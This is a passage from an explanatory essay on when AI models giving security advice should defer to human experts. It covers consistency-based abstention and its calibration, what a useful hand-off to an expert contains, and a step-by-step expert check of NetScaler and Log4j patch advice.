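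These schemes were written for agents, which act, so someone has to adapt them to software that advises. This is mostly simple, because an open port carries the same risk whether an agent or a person opened it. However, such schemes may treat advice as safe in itself. In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, Dave Chismon considers why defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* describes the accompanying framework for estimating the risk of a defensive action, and reports that the lowest-risk actions often involve advising a human. Treating advice as low-risk is reasonable when the human checks it, but apparently that check did not happen at Meta.

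### Small changes that add up, and answers that travel

An administrator trying to connect two systems may ask a model ten questions in an afternoon. The model might advise loosening a firewall rule in one answer, giving a service account more permissions in another, and turning off a certificate check in a third. Each change might seem minor, but the Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance on using AI for cyber defence (2026) describes how such weaknesses can combine. In its scenario, an attacker uses a harmless-looking misconfiguration, excessive permissions and a minor software flaw together to gain higher privileges and move between systems.

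Sorting each request separately will miss the combined effect of several changes. A better approach is to treat all the changes made for one purpose as a single change and review the result before leaving it in place. The company has to keep the list of changes itself, since an assistant may see only one conversation and several colleagues may be working on the same system. Periodically comparing the running configuration with the approved one will pick up changes that nobody listed.

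The answer to a harmless question can also become dangerous if someone uses it for another purpose. Suppose a developer asks what a typical web server configuration looks like. The model gives an example that shows detailed error messages to every visitor, which is convenient for learning. The developer then pastes it into production, the live system that customers use. Judged by its wording, the question asked only for an explanation, so the answer needed no review.

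How serious the advice is depends on how someone uses it. An assistant can help by marking sample commands and settings as unapproved for live systems, but it has no way to track where they are used. A check when the change enters production is more dependable, and it should apply to every configuration, whether a person or a model wrote it. Companies with working change control already have this check. In a company without it, only the developer could notice that an example has become a live configuration.

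### Users with no expert to ask

Home users can ask for advice that has serious consequences and have nobody to review it. Advice to reset a phone, for example, is high-impact by the same criteria a company would use, because a reset can permanently destroy the owner's photos. Telling home users to "consult a professional" is little help if they do not know one, so the assistant has to name a service that deals with the problem and say what to ask it.

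For a lost account or a faulty product, that service is normally the vendor's support. Its staff know the product and may be able to see account records that neither the user nor the model can. But they can't see the rest of the user's situation, and some vendors offer only an automated recovery form. Users should reach support through the vendor's app or website, because fraudsters advertise fake support numbers.

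Public agencies can also help. The NCSC has pages for individuals with a hacked account or an infected device, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre takes incident reports on 1300 CYBER1. The Isle of Man guidance realistically allows a "trusted source" as an alternative to a qualified person. A current help page can confirm the correct steps, but the user still has to judge whether those steps fit the case.

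A person who suspects that a partner is monitoring their phone needs to talk to a victim-support service before a technician. The service's advisers may not know how to find spyware, but they can help the person decide when it would be safe to make changes to the phone. The assistant should suggest contacting the service from a device the partner cannot access, and withhold removal instructions until the person has a safety plan. If the person is in immediate danger, the assistant should refer them to the emergency services.

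A support agent may never see the model's answer and usually can't stop the user from following it, so none of this is full expert review. The assistant can partly compensate by starting with steps the user can undo. For an infected laptop, it can suggest disconnecting from the internet and changing important passwords from another device, and leave a full reset until the user has confirmed that their files are safe. If the user cannot get help and nobody's physical safety is at stake, the assistant should still explain the reset and what it will erase, because refusing to answer may only send the user to a worse source.

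### Keeping routine changes out of the queue

These criteria could send almost all security advice to review, because most of it affects protection or access. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's wording is also broad. It calls for human approval of "high impact or state-changing actions", and any edit to a setting changes a system's state. Reviewers who receive hundreds of trivial requests will have less time for the identity provider's policy and may start approving requests by habit.

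The same guidance allows AI systems to act on their own when the actions are narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible. A company can apply that rule to advice by having an expert review a routine procedure once, then letting staff follow it without further review. For example, the expert might approve opening the standard port for encrypted web traffic on new public web servers built from the company's template. The approval would state which servers it covers, who may make the change and how to reverse it. Staff can act on an assistant's advice if it matches the procedure, but a suggestion to use a different port or change an older server goes to review.

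Companies can also redesign changes so that more of them qualify. *Tips for Leaders on Delegating Security Work to AI Agents*, a practitioner's cheat sheet, recommends disabling unused firewall rules instead of deleting them, so that a mistake is easy to reverse. It also proposes setting an expiry date for each permission an agent has to act alone, and reconsidering the permission sooner if, for example, people have to undo two of the agent's actions in a quarter. Both safeguards suit pre-approved advice, because an approved procedure can become unsafe when the network changes.

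The main risk is approving a change as routine when it isn't. ITPro reports Chismon's warning that more research is needed on how to prove that supposedly low-risk actions are low risk. One of his examples is using traffic logs to show that an organisation knows every route by which clients connect. Without that knowledge, closing an apparently unused port could cut off a customer whose system connects once a month. Pre-approval therefore works best for changes that the company has made many times and can reverse quickly. It would suit a monthly browser update on office laptops far better than a patch for the controller of a running plant.

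## How an assistant can tell that it should defer

The consequences of a mistake show which advice could do serious damage, but not which advice is wrong. An assistant that could recognise its own weak answers could hold back a doubtful suggestion even if it looked routine. Asking the model how sure it is helps little, because hedging separates wrong answers from right ones only slightly better than chance. An assistant can instead generate several answers and measure how well they agree. *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) describes a system that does this for incident response, the work of stopping an attack and restoring the affected systems.

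### Measuring agreement

The model receives a description of the network, its security logs and a list of the actions already taken. It proposes several possible next actions (three in the experiments) and predicts how many more actions recovery would take after each. Recovery means containing the attack, establishing its extent, preserving the evidence, removing the attacker, closing the weakness and restoring the service.

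The system turns the predictions into a consistency score:

consistency = exp(−β × variance of the predictions)

The variance is the average squared distance of the predictions from their mean. The constant β, which the team set to 0.9, controls how quickly the score falls as the predictions spread out. Identical predictions score 1 and very different ones score close to 0. The system abstains if the score is at or below a threshold, which was also 0.9 in the experiments. Otherwise, it recommends the action with the shortest predicted recovery.

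| Predicted actions remaining | Variance | Consistency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5.5 | 0.06 | 0.95 | Proceed |
| 5, 5, 6 | 0.22 | 0.82 | Defer |
| 10, 12, 11 | 0.67 | 0.55 | Defer |
| 5, 60, 120 | about 2,200 | about 0 | Defer |

The last two rows are examples from the paper. It describes 10, 12 and 11 as similar estimates, but the system would still abstain on them. With these settings, the system proceeds on whole-number predictions only when all three are identical.

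The score compares the predicted recovery times, not the actions themselves. In the paper's example, the candidate actions are isolating a database server, blocking an internet address and updating the firewall rules. These would count as perfectly consistent if the model predicted the same number of steps after each, and so would two contradictory instructions.

When the system abstains, it collects feedback on the action it would have recommended, adds the feedback to the prompt and generates new candidates. Hammar and colleagues suggest getting this feedback by testing the action in a digital twin (a virtual copy of the network) or by asking a security expert. The loop continues until a set of candidates passes, although an operator can stop it after a few rounds. Abstaining therefore amounts to deferring only if the company chooses an expert to give the feedback.

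### Calibrating the threshold

To set the threshold, the team gave the model example incidents, checked its suggestions by hand, and collected 100 sets of candidate actions in which the one it would have recommended was a hallucination. The paper defines a hallucination as an action that brings recovery no closer, such as patching a flaw the system doesn't have or shutting down an unrelated component. Because this definition measures progress in steps rather than hours, an action that cut off customers for an afternoon could still count as correct unless the company added a rule about keeping the service available.

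To let through at most 5% of wrong actions, the method multiplies 101 by 0.95 and rounds up, which gives 96. The threshold is the 96th-lowest of the 100 scores, so only four of the known mistakes would have passed. The score of a new mistake from the same kind of incident is equally likely to fall in any of the 101 positions around the old scores. Five of those are above the threshold, so its chance of passing is 5 in 101, or just under 5%.

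The guarantee would hold for other ways of scoring consistency too, but it always needs enough confirmed mistakes. With fewer than 19, a rule with a 5% limit abstains every time, and a 1% limit needs at least 99. An expert would have to find and confirm that many wrong answers before the system could save anyone time.

### What the 5% limit covers

The limit means that at most 5% of wrong actions pass. The share of passing actions that are wrong can still exceed 5%, although the paper's description of the limit as a bound on the "hallucination probability" is easy to misread as a cap on that share.

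Suppose the model proposes 1,000 actions, of which 200 are wrong. If 5% of the wrong actions and 80% of the right ones pass, 10 wrong actions and 640 right ones pass, so about 1.5% of the passed actions are wrong. On harder incidents, the model might get 600 of the 1,000 wrong. At the same pass rates, 30 wrong actions and 320 right ones pass, so about 8.6% of the passed actions are wrong. The guarantee holds in both cases because only 5% of the wrong actions pass.

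Being too cautious about right actions also raises the share of passed actions that are wrong. If only 20% of the right actions in the first example passed, 10 of the 170 passed actions would be wrong, or 5.9%.

An administrator who is about to follow a recommendation needs to know what share of accepted answers are wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a rule for question answering that limits this share directly. The rule uses questions with known answers to estimate the error rate among accepted answers at each possible threshold. It adds a margin because the number of questions is limited, then picks the most permissive threshold that still meets the target. This is closer to what a company needs, but if the model starts getting more questions wrong, the share of errors among accepted answers can exceed the target,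 even if each wrong answer is no more likely to pass than before. The 5% limit would still hold in that case.

### The test on 25 incidents

Hammar and colleagues tested their system on 25 incidents from four public collections of attack data, including malware, denial-of-service attacks and multi-stage intrusions. A fairly small model with extra training in incident response generated the actions. The average probability of a hallucinated action was 0.02 with abstention and 0.06 without it.

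The complete system needed 12.02 actions on average to recover, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the three larger models in the comparison, needed 16.21. The fall from 0.06 to 0.02 is the relevant result for judging the value of deferral. The gap in actions doesn't measure that value, because the three larger models are now old and had neither the special training nor the step that compares predicted outcomes.

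On average, the system requested feedback 2.24 times, apparently per incident, and 1.13 of those requests were unnecessary. If an expert had answered every request, about half of the interruptions would have been about suggestions that were already sound. Two interruptions are tolerable during an attack that takes a dozen steps to clear up, but the same false-alarm rate would be a heavier burden for a help desk that gets hundreds of questions a day.

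The feedback was a text explaining why an action was effective or ineffective. The paper does not specify who or what wrote it, so it is unclear whether an expert took part. Because the team had already prepared a correct response plan for each incident, the feedback may have been better than anything an operator could get during a real attack. The test is evidence that abstention helps when good feedback follows, but it does not measure human review.

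The improvement is also smaller than one might expect from the 5% limit. If 6% of actions are wrong and only 5% of those pass, wrong actions should make up less than 1% of what gets through, but in the test they made up 2%. Retries may explain part of the difference. The limit applies to each new set of candidates, so if the model stays wrong for five independent rounds, the chance that a wrong action passes can reach 23%. The test incidents may also have differed from the calibration cases.

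### Consistent mistakes and unfamiliar products

Agreement is useful evidence only if a model's mistakes vary from one attempt to the next. A model that has learned an outdated instruction may build all three candidates on it and predict the same recovery time for each, which gives a perfect score. Using several models would not always help, since they all did badly on some of the same HelpBench questions.

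The same model predicts the recovery times, so they are not independent evidence either. If it wrongly treats a firewall command as taking effect immediately, it will recommend the command and also predict a quick recovery.

The team's earlier paper, *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (2025), works out how accurate such predictions have to be. In that version, the model simulates the rest of the recovery after each candidate, and the system picks the action with the shortest simulation. If at least one candidate is useful, the system is certain to choose a useful one when

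δ > 2η × J × (J′ + 1)

Here δ is the smallest reduction in recovery time that a useful action brings, and η measures the error in the model's predictions of each action's effects, on a scale from 0 to 2. J and J′ are the longest expected recovery times, in reality and according to the model. If J and J′ are both ten actions and every useful action shortens recovery by one action, η must be below 1/220, which means the model can assign no more than about 0.2% of the probability to the wrong outcomes.

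Few models could meet that standard for an unfamiliar network. The method can still help when they fall short, and it did in the team's experiments. But hallucinations declined more slowly than the theory predicted as the number of candidates grew, which the team took as a sign that the theory's conditions were not fully met.

The earlier paper rejects having an operator check every action for hallucination because this "defeats the purpose" of using a model. It later recommends human validation before execution in most cases. The two positions are compatible if the operator checks only the actions the system recommends, not the candidates it discarded.

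Another weakness of calibration is that it assumes new cases resemble old ones. All the servers in one of the four test collections ran Windows XP. A threshold based on incidents like those comes with no guarantee for a firewall that went on sale last month. The model has probably seen little text about the new firewall, so it may also make more mistakes about it. The company can recalibrate only after an expert has confirmed enough of those mistakes.

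### Better signals than stated confidence

Agreement seems to be a better guide than a model's stated confidence. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) ranked answers by confidence, discarded the least confident and measured the accuracy of the rest. Accuracy rose much faster with the study's agreement-based score than with the alternatives, and the gains from stated confidence levelled off.

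*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) suggests that a model may report high confidence because it has settled on an answer, whether or not the answer is right. Letting models abstain was more informative than asking for their confidence. Four reasoning models each worked through four sets of questions, and in all 16 combinations they abstained more often on questions they had answered wrongly than on ones they had answered correctly. However, overall abstention rates ranged from 4% to 46%, so a company should measure how often its model abstains on the company's own questions before relying on abstention.

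Another option is to have a second model look for faults. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), one model breaks an answer into steps and defends it, while another searches for weaknesses and then accepts, challenges or rejects it. This could expose a contradiction that a model repeats in all its answers, but it is less likely to catch an outdated fact if both models were trained on the same outdated pages.

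*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes a method for approving changes to computing infrastructure. The method adjusts a model's stated confidence using the outcomes of past cases, the model's reliability in the field, the completeness of the evidence and the observed correlation between models. Correlation matters because five models that make the same mistakes provide little more evidence than one.

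Completeness of evidence is the easiest of these for a company to use, because it requires no calibration. If an assistant recommends a firewall update without knowing which version the device runs, the evidence is incomplete, no matter how often the model repeats the recommendation. The software can check each recommendation against a fixed list of required facts and hold it back if any are missing.

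### Busy and tired experts

Deferral helps only if the expert is more likely than the model to be right about the case. According to the review in *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026), learning-to-defer systems usually account for this by modeling the performance of the human who would take over, whereas plain abstention involves deciding only whether the machine should answer. A network engineer who configures a particular firewall every week might answer a question about it better than the model would. The same engineer might do no better than the model on an industrial controller, and the assistant should pass that case to someone who knows the plant.

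An expert's reliability also changes during the day. Mou and Wynn (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, point out that fatigue and cognitive biases affect reliability, yet most earlier work assumed it was fixed. Their system uses an expert's recent results to predict how reliable the next decision will be. It outperformed earlier methods in image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech detection. Applying it to security would be harder because it needs prompt feedback on each decision, and a bad firewall rule may go unnoticed for months.

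Deferring a question adds to the expert's queue. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) considers an assistant that must weigh the resulting delay against the chance of a wrong answer. The model's accuracy at each level of confidence is unknown at first, and the assistant can learn it only from the questions it defers, because no expert checks the answers it releases.

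One method makes a cautious estimate of the model's accuracy at each confidence level and defers to an expert when that estimate is too low. Deferring also provides the feedback the method needs to improve its estimates. The total loss from its early mistakes then grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, provided no confidence level falls exactly where answering and deferring are equally good. A company can apply the same idea more simply by sending experts a random sample of the model's confident answers. Without that sample, the company would have no systematic way to discover that the model is confidently wrong about a particular product.

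If the assistant deferred less when the review queue was long, it would release more answers without review during an attack, when experts are busiest and mistakes do the most harm. High-impact advice should stay in the queue however long it is, and the company should shorten the wait by finding another reviewer or deferring fewer minor questions.

### Why confident advice still needs review

The same error rate can be acceptable for one kind of change and unacceptable for another. If 1.5% of passed recommendations are wrong, a company that makes 200 changes to spare test machines can expect three mistakes, and someone may have to reinstall those machines. Three mistakes in 200 changes to the identity provider's access policy could lock out staff or give strangers access.

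None of the confidence scores described above accounts for this difference, but Hammar and colleagues suggest setting a stricter threshold for some tasks than for others. They consider a low risk of hallucination necessary for automated incident response, but accept a higher risk when the model only advises, for example when it helps an analyst search for signs of an intruder. As with other schemes that treat advice as low-risk, this is reasonable only if the person who receives the advice checks it.

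An assistant should first consider how serious a mistake would be. If it would be serious, the assistant should send the recommendation to an expert, whatever the confidence score. Otherwise, a low score is a reason to look up more information, ask the user a question or defer. For high-impact advice, the score can still help the reviewer find the steps on which the model's answers disagreed, but a high score should never be a reason to release the advice without review.

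Expert review is expensive, and experts will approve most of the advice they see because a good model is usually right. But without review, users have to rely on the model's confidence in the cases where a confident mistake would do the most harm. Checking that the model gives the same answer each time can't rule out such a mistake, because the model may have learned a wrong fact and be repeating it.

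### What OpenAI expects of its models

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document about how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) asks an assistant to express uncertainty whenever doing so should influence the user's behaviour. The assistant should consider both how uncertain it is and what could happen if the user relied on a wrong answer. When it lacks confidence, it should use a tool to find more information, hedge, or explain that it cannot answer confidently.

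The document also ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. By this ranking, withholding a bad firewall command is better than giving it with "I think" attached. But the ranking doesn't include how much worse each outcome is than the one before it, so the assistant can't use it to determine how likely an error must be before it should withhold an answer.

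The guidance on professional advice is less helpful for security. It covers "sensitive or important topics", with law, medicine and finance as examples. On these, the assistant should give information and a short disclaimer but leave definitive advice to a licensed professional. Security could count as an important topic, but most firewall administrators do not need a licence, so a company told to "consult a licensed professional" would be no clearer about who should check the change.

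One of OpenAI's examples shows that a general disclaimer does not itself help a user decide. In the example, a user asks whether to buy a certain company's shares. OpenAI rejects a reply that says the assistant is not a licensed adviser and then lists general considerations such as goals and risk tolerance. The acceptable reply also declines to give direct financial advice, but it makes a useful point about index funds and offers to look up analysts' reports.

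OpenAI asks the assistant to leave out nonessential details it is uncertain about. This guidance suits a conversation better than an expert review. It prevents some false statements, but it could also hide a doubtful step from the reviewer. When advice is going to an expert, the assistant should keep the detail and mark it as unconfirmed.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec a "formal framework for model behavior". The Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, so it is not evidence of how they do behave. Its section on uncertainty is a guideline, the lowest of the document's five levels of authority, so a company that builds its own assistant can set stricter rules for deferral.

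OpenAI has since changed both the Model Spec and its models. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI revised the Model Spec in August 2026 to clarify how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". In March 2026, an update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced caveats that the company considered unnecessary. Removing caveats need not make advice riskier, because people soon learn to skip a warning that appears on every answer. But with fewer warnings, it is more important that those remaining are specific.

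### What a useful hand-off contains

A hand-off is the material an assistant gives the expert when it defers. It should let the expert begin checking without first working out what the model has assumed. The system built by Hammar and colleagues provides part of this by prompting the model for an action and an explanation of why the action is needed. The resulting plan usually runs to two or three pages. The explanation helps the expert follow the reasoning, but the expert also needs to know which facts the model looked up and which it assumed.

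Suppose an administrator asks how to deal with a newly published flaw in the company's firewall, and the assistant recommends installing an update. The hand-off should state that nobody has approved the recommendation and explain why the assistant deferred, in this case because a failed update could cut off the whole office. It should then set out each claim separately:

| Claim | Source and date | Still unchecked |
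|---|---|---|
| The flaw affects this firewall model | Vendor's advisory, revised 2 October, fetched today | Whether the vendor has revised it again |
| The recommended release fixes the flaw | Same advisory | Whether the release has known faults of its own |
| The firewall runs an affected version | Assumed from the administrator's description | The version on the device |
| The remote connection will survive the update | None | The remote access settings and a way in if the connection fails |

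The table separates the two claims that came from a document from the two that did not, whereas an ordinary answer might state all four with equal confidence in one paragraph. The expert can confirm the first two by opening the advisory, but has to check the others on the device. The last two also contain the mistakes most likely to leave the company with an unsuitable update or a locked-out administrator.

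The date matters as much as the source. "According to the vendor" could refer to an advisory the assistant has just fetched or to one it saw in training two years ago. The assistant should give the document's date and the date it read the document. If it is relying on memory, it should list the source as "none", even if it can produce a plausible title.

The software should fill in the source column from its record of retrieved documents, because a model that can invent a CVE description can also invent a citation. The record ensures that the document exists and that the expert can open the same copy, but it does not prove that the document supports the claim.

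ChatGPT's standing disclaimer about checking important facts is the same whatever the model has written, so it cannot alert the administrator to check the remote connection in particular. At Meta, where a general disclaimer did not help, a line stating that nobody had tested the advice would have given the employee a specific reason to stop, although we cannot know whether the employee would have done so.

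A detailed hand-off with a neat table can make weak advice look well checked. The "still unchecked" column lists only the gaps that the assistant has identified, so any step it left out of the advice will be missing from the table too. The expert should use the table to decide where to start, then compare the whole recommendation with the vendor's procedure.

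## What the expert checks, and against which sources

An expert who receives a hand-off has to turn it into questions that a document or a device can answer. A full check has nine steps:

1. Split the advice into single claims.
2. Confirm that the CVE number or product feature exists.
3. Find the vendor's current advisory and its revision date.
4. Match the affected versions to the installed one.
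5. Read the configuration to see whether the flaw or setting applies.
6. Look for follow-up steps.
7. Test the change on a copy or with a small group.
8. Prepare a way back.
9. Record who approved what, and why.

CVE-2025-5777, a flaw in Citrix NetScaler, shows why each step is needed. NetScaler is a network appliance that, according to NHS England's *Citrix Releases Critical Security Updates for NetScaler ADC and NetScaler Gateway*, combines a load balancer, a web firewall and a VPN gateway. Companies often use it to let staff log in from home. The flaw lets an outsider read parts of the appliance's memory, which may contain session tokens. A session token shows that a user has already logged in, so anyone who steals one can take over the session without a password or second factor.

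Suppose a company has two NetScaler appliances on version 13.1 and an older one on version 13.0 in a branch office. An administrator asks about the flaw, and an assistant replies that it is in the management interface and that upgrading to the latest version will fix it.

### Splitting the advice into claims

The assistant states that the number refers to a NetScaler flaw, that the flaw is in the management interface, and that a later version fixes it. It also implies that the company's appliances have the flaw and that nothing remains to be done after the upgrade. An expert can find such implied claims by asking what must be true for the advice to work. The expert should check them at least as carefully as the stated claims, because the administrator will rely on them without having read them.

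### Confirming the flaw and its description

The CVE record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-5777* (2025), names the products NetScaler ADC and NetScaler Gateway, so the assistant has the right flaw. But the description contradicts the claim about the management interface. It places the flaw in appliances that work as a gateway for remote users or as an "AAA virtual server", which handles logins.

In the first days after publication, the same lookup would have supported the assistant's mistaken answer. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) copies CVE records, adds analysis and keeps a log of changes. According to the log in NIST's *CVE-2025-5777*, Citrix submitted a description on 17 June 2025 that placed the flaw "on the NetScaler Management Interface", and replaced it on 23 June. A model that learned the first description would be repeating what the official record contained for those six days.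 The correction made the flaw look much more urgent, because companies can keep a management interface off the internet but have to expose a gateway for remote staff. Benjamin Harris, chief executive of the security company watchTowr, told Computer Weekly that the flaw now seemed "significantly more painful than perhaps first signalled".

Citrix's account of the error is misleading. Shetty (2025) writes in *NetScaler Critical Security Updates for CVE-2025-6543 and CVE-2025-5777*, a post on Citrix's blog, that the NIST website "initially erroneously identified" the management interface and that "they subsequently updated the description". NIST's log lists Citrix as the source of both the original text and the correction.

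Product features have no equivalent of a CVE record, so the expert has to check the product's documentation to confirm that a setting exists. The documentation must be for the installed version, which may not be the newest.

### Finding the current advisory

The vendor's advisory for this flaw is Citrix's *NetScaler ADC and NetScaler Gateway Security Bulletin for CVE-2025-5349 and CVE-2025-5777*. Citrix published it on 17 June 2025 and has revised it twice. In July 2025 it added a link to a blog post about checking logs, and in July 2026 it made what it calls "minor text formatting" changes. An expert who sees only the latest date might think the instructions have changed, so the list of revisions is worth reading too.

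A vendor may not update its advisory when there is news about a flaw, so the expert should also read the vendor's related posts. On 10 July 2025, CISA, the US cyber security agency, added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Shetty's post gained a notice about this the next day, but the bulletin's list of revisions has no entry for it.

An expert who relies on an early version of an advisory can miss later corrections, such as those for Log4Shell, a flaw in the Log4j logging component that many Java programs use. In December 2021, an entry in the issue tracker of Apache, which maintains Log4j, told users to upgrade to release 2.15.0 or, from release 2.10 onwards, set the option "log4j2.formatMsgNoLookups" to true. On 14 December, Hilliard (2021), in *Log4j mitigation*, warned a mailing list of network operators that Apache no longer considered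 the option sufficient. Apache now recommended upgrading to release 2.16.0 or deleting the part of Log4j that made the attack possible. SANS ISC, a security monitoring centre, quoted Apache's explanation that attackers could still reach the flaw through other paths in the code.

An expert would approve the option if a model suggested it today and the expert checked only that it exists and that Apache once recommended it. SANS ISC wrote that release 2.16.0 fixed the problem completely "so far at least", and the same caution applies to any fixed version an assistant names.

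### Matching the installed version

Citrix numbers its releases by branch and build, so 13.1-58.32 is build 58.32 of branch 13.1. The bulletin gives a different threshold for each branch and edition:

| Branch | First build without CVE-2025-5777 |
|---|---|
| 14.1 | 14.1-43.56 |
| 13.1 | 13.1-58.32 |
| 13.1-FIPS and 13.1-NDcPP | 13.1-37.235 |
| 12.1-FIPS | 12.1-55.328 |
| 13.0 and standard 12.1 | None |

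FIPS and NDcPP are editions for customers who need certified security. The expert has to find out the edition as well as the version, because build numbers can't be safely compared across editions. In version 13.1, build 37.235 of the FIPS edition has the fix, but the higher-numbered build 50 of the standard edition does not.

The appliance in the branch office is a bigger problem. Citrix no longer supports version 13.0 or standard 12.1, and the bulletin lists both as vulnerable. Installing the latest build of 13.0 would leave the flaw open, so the company has to upgrade the appliance to a supported version, which is a larger job than a routine update. Shetty confirms that Citrix has no plans to fix 13.0, although customers who pay for extended support can contact Citrix.

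The CVE record suggests the opposite. It lists affected builds only for 14.1 and 13.1 and marks every other version "unaffected" by default. A scanner that follows the record literally will report the branch-office appliance as safe. The NVD's list of affected versions also omits 13.0 and standard 12.1, so an expert who consulted both databases would get the same wrong answer from both. Old products are often missing from such lists only because nobody checked them. Apache's team, for example, does not check vulnerabilities reported in Log4j 1 after August 2015, according to its *Security* page.

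"Latest" is also a moving target. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2025-022* (2025) recommended the latest version of NetScaler, and its thresholds were already higher than those in the table above. Citrix had by then fixed another flaw, and Citrix's *NetScaler ADC and NetScaler Gateway Security Bulletin for CVE-2025-6543* required newer builds. The required builds have risen repeatedly since, according to Citrix's *NetScaler ADC and NetScaler Gateway Security Bulletin for CVE-2026-19489 and CVE-2026-19490*, Help Net Security's *CISA flags new exploited NetScaler flaw as attackers crash appliances (CVE-2026-88779)* (2026), iTnews' *NetScaler builds that fixed zero-days carry critical flaw, too* and Alum (2026), in *NetScaler CVE-2026-120868*:

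| Date | Flaw | Fixed build, 14.1 | Fixed build, 13.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | CVE-2025-5777 | 43.56 | 58.32 |
| June 2025 | CVE-2025-6543 | 47.46 | 59.19 |
| August 2026 | CVE-2026-19490 | 73.32 | 63.21 |
| Early October 2026 | CVE-2026-88779 | 73.41 | 64.28 |
| October 2026 | CVE-2026-107406 | 73.46 | 64.29 |
| November 2026 | CVE-2026-120868 | 73.57 | 64.39 |

An assistant that relied on documents from June 2025 might recommend build 43.56, which fixes CVE-2025-5777 but leaves the appliance open to CVE-2026-19490. Attackers were exploiting the latter by 7 September 2026, according to CSA Singapore's *Active Exploitation of Vulnerability in NetScaler ADC and NetScaler Gateway* (2026). The expert should therefore check on the day of the change which build to install. The November builds in the table come from a security company's blog, so the expert should confirm them in Citrix's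 bulletin before using them.

### Reading the configuration

An appliance running a vulnerable version is exposed to CVE-2025-5777 only if it works as a gateway or an AAA virtual server. The 2025 bulletin states this condition but does not explain how to check it. Citrix's August 2026 bulletin, which covers a different flaw with a similar condition, instructs administrators to search the configuration for "add vpn vserver" and "add authentication vserver". These commands create the same kinds of virtual server, so the search should work for the older flaw too. The expert should run it on every appliance, because a network diagram may leave out a gateway added for a temporary project.

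Finding neither command would rule out CVE-2025-5777, but the update would still be necessary. The same bulletin covers CVE-2025-5349, which, unlike CVE-2025-5777, is in the management interface and affects any appliance whose management addresses an attacker can reach. An administrator who asks about only one CVE may not learn of the other.

Sometimes the version determines which settings matter. According to the August 2026 bulletin, CVE-2026-19490 affects every gateway on build 14.1-43.55 or earlier. From build 14.1-43.56 onward, it affects only gateways with a "SAML action", a setting for single sign-on through another service. An assistant given the build but not the configuration can't determine whether a newer gateway is exposed.

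The expert should also confirm who runs the system. Citrix updates its cloud services itself, so a company that uses only those has nothing to install.

### Looking for follow-up steps

The upgrade closes the flaw but does not cancel tokens that an attacker has already stolen. Citrix therefore recommends ending all ICA and PCoIP sessions, two kinds of remote desktop connection, once every appliance in a linked group has a fixed build. The upgrades come first because an attacker might steal new tokens from any appliance that still lacks the fix. An administrator who followed the assistant's advice would fully update the appliance but might leave an intruder logged in.

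Citrix's bulletin still lists only two kinds of session to end, which is probably too few. In *Kwetsbaarheden verholpen in Citrix NetScaler ADC en NetScaler Gateway* (2025), the Dutch national cyber security centre (NCSC-NL) advised organisations on 18 July 2025 to end three more: RDP sessions (another kind of remote desktop connection), AAA login sessions and persistent load-balancing sessions. NHS England added the same three that day, citing research that attackers could steal AAA session cookies.

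NHS England's alert gives five commands for ending sessions and links to Citrix's bulletin beneath them, but the bulletin contains only two of the five. If an assistant copied all five and cited Citrix, an expert who opened the link might delete the other three, thinking the model had invented them. The expert should look for another source before rejecting a claim that the cited source does not support.

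The company also needs to know whether anyone used the flaw before the upgrade. Shetty (2025), in *Evaluating NetScaler logs for indicators of attempted exploitation of CVE-2025-5777*, suggests searching the logs for rejected logins that contain unusual characters and for sessions in which the user's network address changes. He notes that these checks may not find every attack. The appliance may keep only a few days of logs, so a company that does not store them elsewhere should copy them before doing anything else. In October 2026, watchTowr likewise told administrators to preserve evidence before installing the update for a later NetScaler flaw.

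### Testing and preparing a way back

Security updates can stop people from working. Shetty warns that builds 14.1-47.46 and 13.1-59.19 may break the login page because they turn on a browser protection that restricts which scripts a page can run. The problem mainly affects logins that depend on custom scripts, including some that use SAML or Duo, a service for confirming logins with a second factor. The administrator's test should include every login method the company uses, because a password-only login may work while most of the staff can't get in.

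Installing these builds and testing the login page was better than installing the older build that first fixed CVE-2025-5777. The older build would have avoided the problem, but it would have left CVE-2025-6543 open, and attackers were already exploiting that vulnerability.

The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium recommended installing the NetScaler updates "with the highest priority after thorough testing". CISA gave US federal agencies one day to install them. A company that already has its tests prepared can come close to both testing thoroughly and meeting that deadline. If it has two linked appliances, it can upgrade the standby one, try each login method, and then move users to it.

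Planning a rollback is harder for a security update than for other changes, because restoring the old version also restores the flaw. The company can try to fix the broken login page in the new build using Citrix's support article before considering the old build. It should also save the configuration and make sure the administrator can reach the appliance without going through the gateway. If it has to restore the old build, it should close outside access first.

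Before undoing an update, the expert should find out whether the update caused the fault. Help Net Security describes Reddit reports from October 2026 of appliances that crashed and restarted after administrators had installed fixes for eight flaws. Citrix reported targeted attacks that used a different flaw, CVE-2026-88779, though a faulty update would have been the obvious explanation. According to iTnews, watchTowr's researchers reportedly suspected that attackers were causing the crashes to speed up their exploitation of CVE-2026-88771, one of the eight flaws. Restoring the previous build would have reopened that flaw and could have helped the attackers.

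### Recording the decision

The record should name the person who approved the change and list the sources they used, with revision dates. It should also include the version and settings before the change, the test results, anything still unchecked, and the reason for any departure from the vendor's instructions. In the NetScaler case, the expert might write that the company ended five kinds of session instead of two because of NCSC-NL's advice.

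Such records are most useful when advice changes. A company that had noted which servers relied on the Log4j option could have found them quickly when Apache withdrew the recommendation. Without a record, the company would have had to inspect every server, including those it believed it had already protected.

### What each source can settle

| Source | What it can settle | What it cannot settle |
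|---|---|---|
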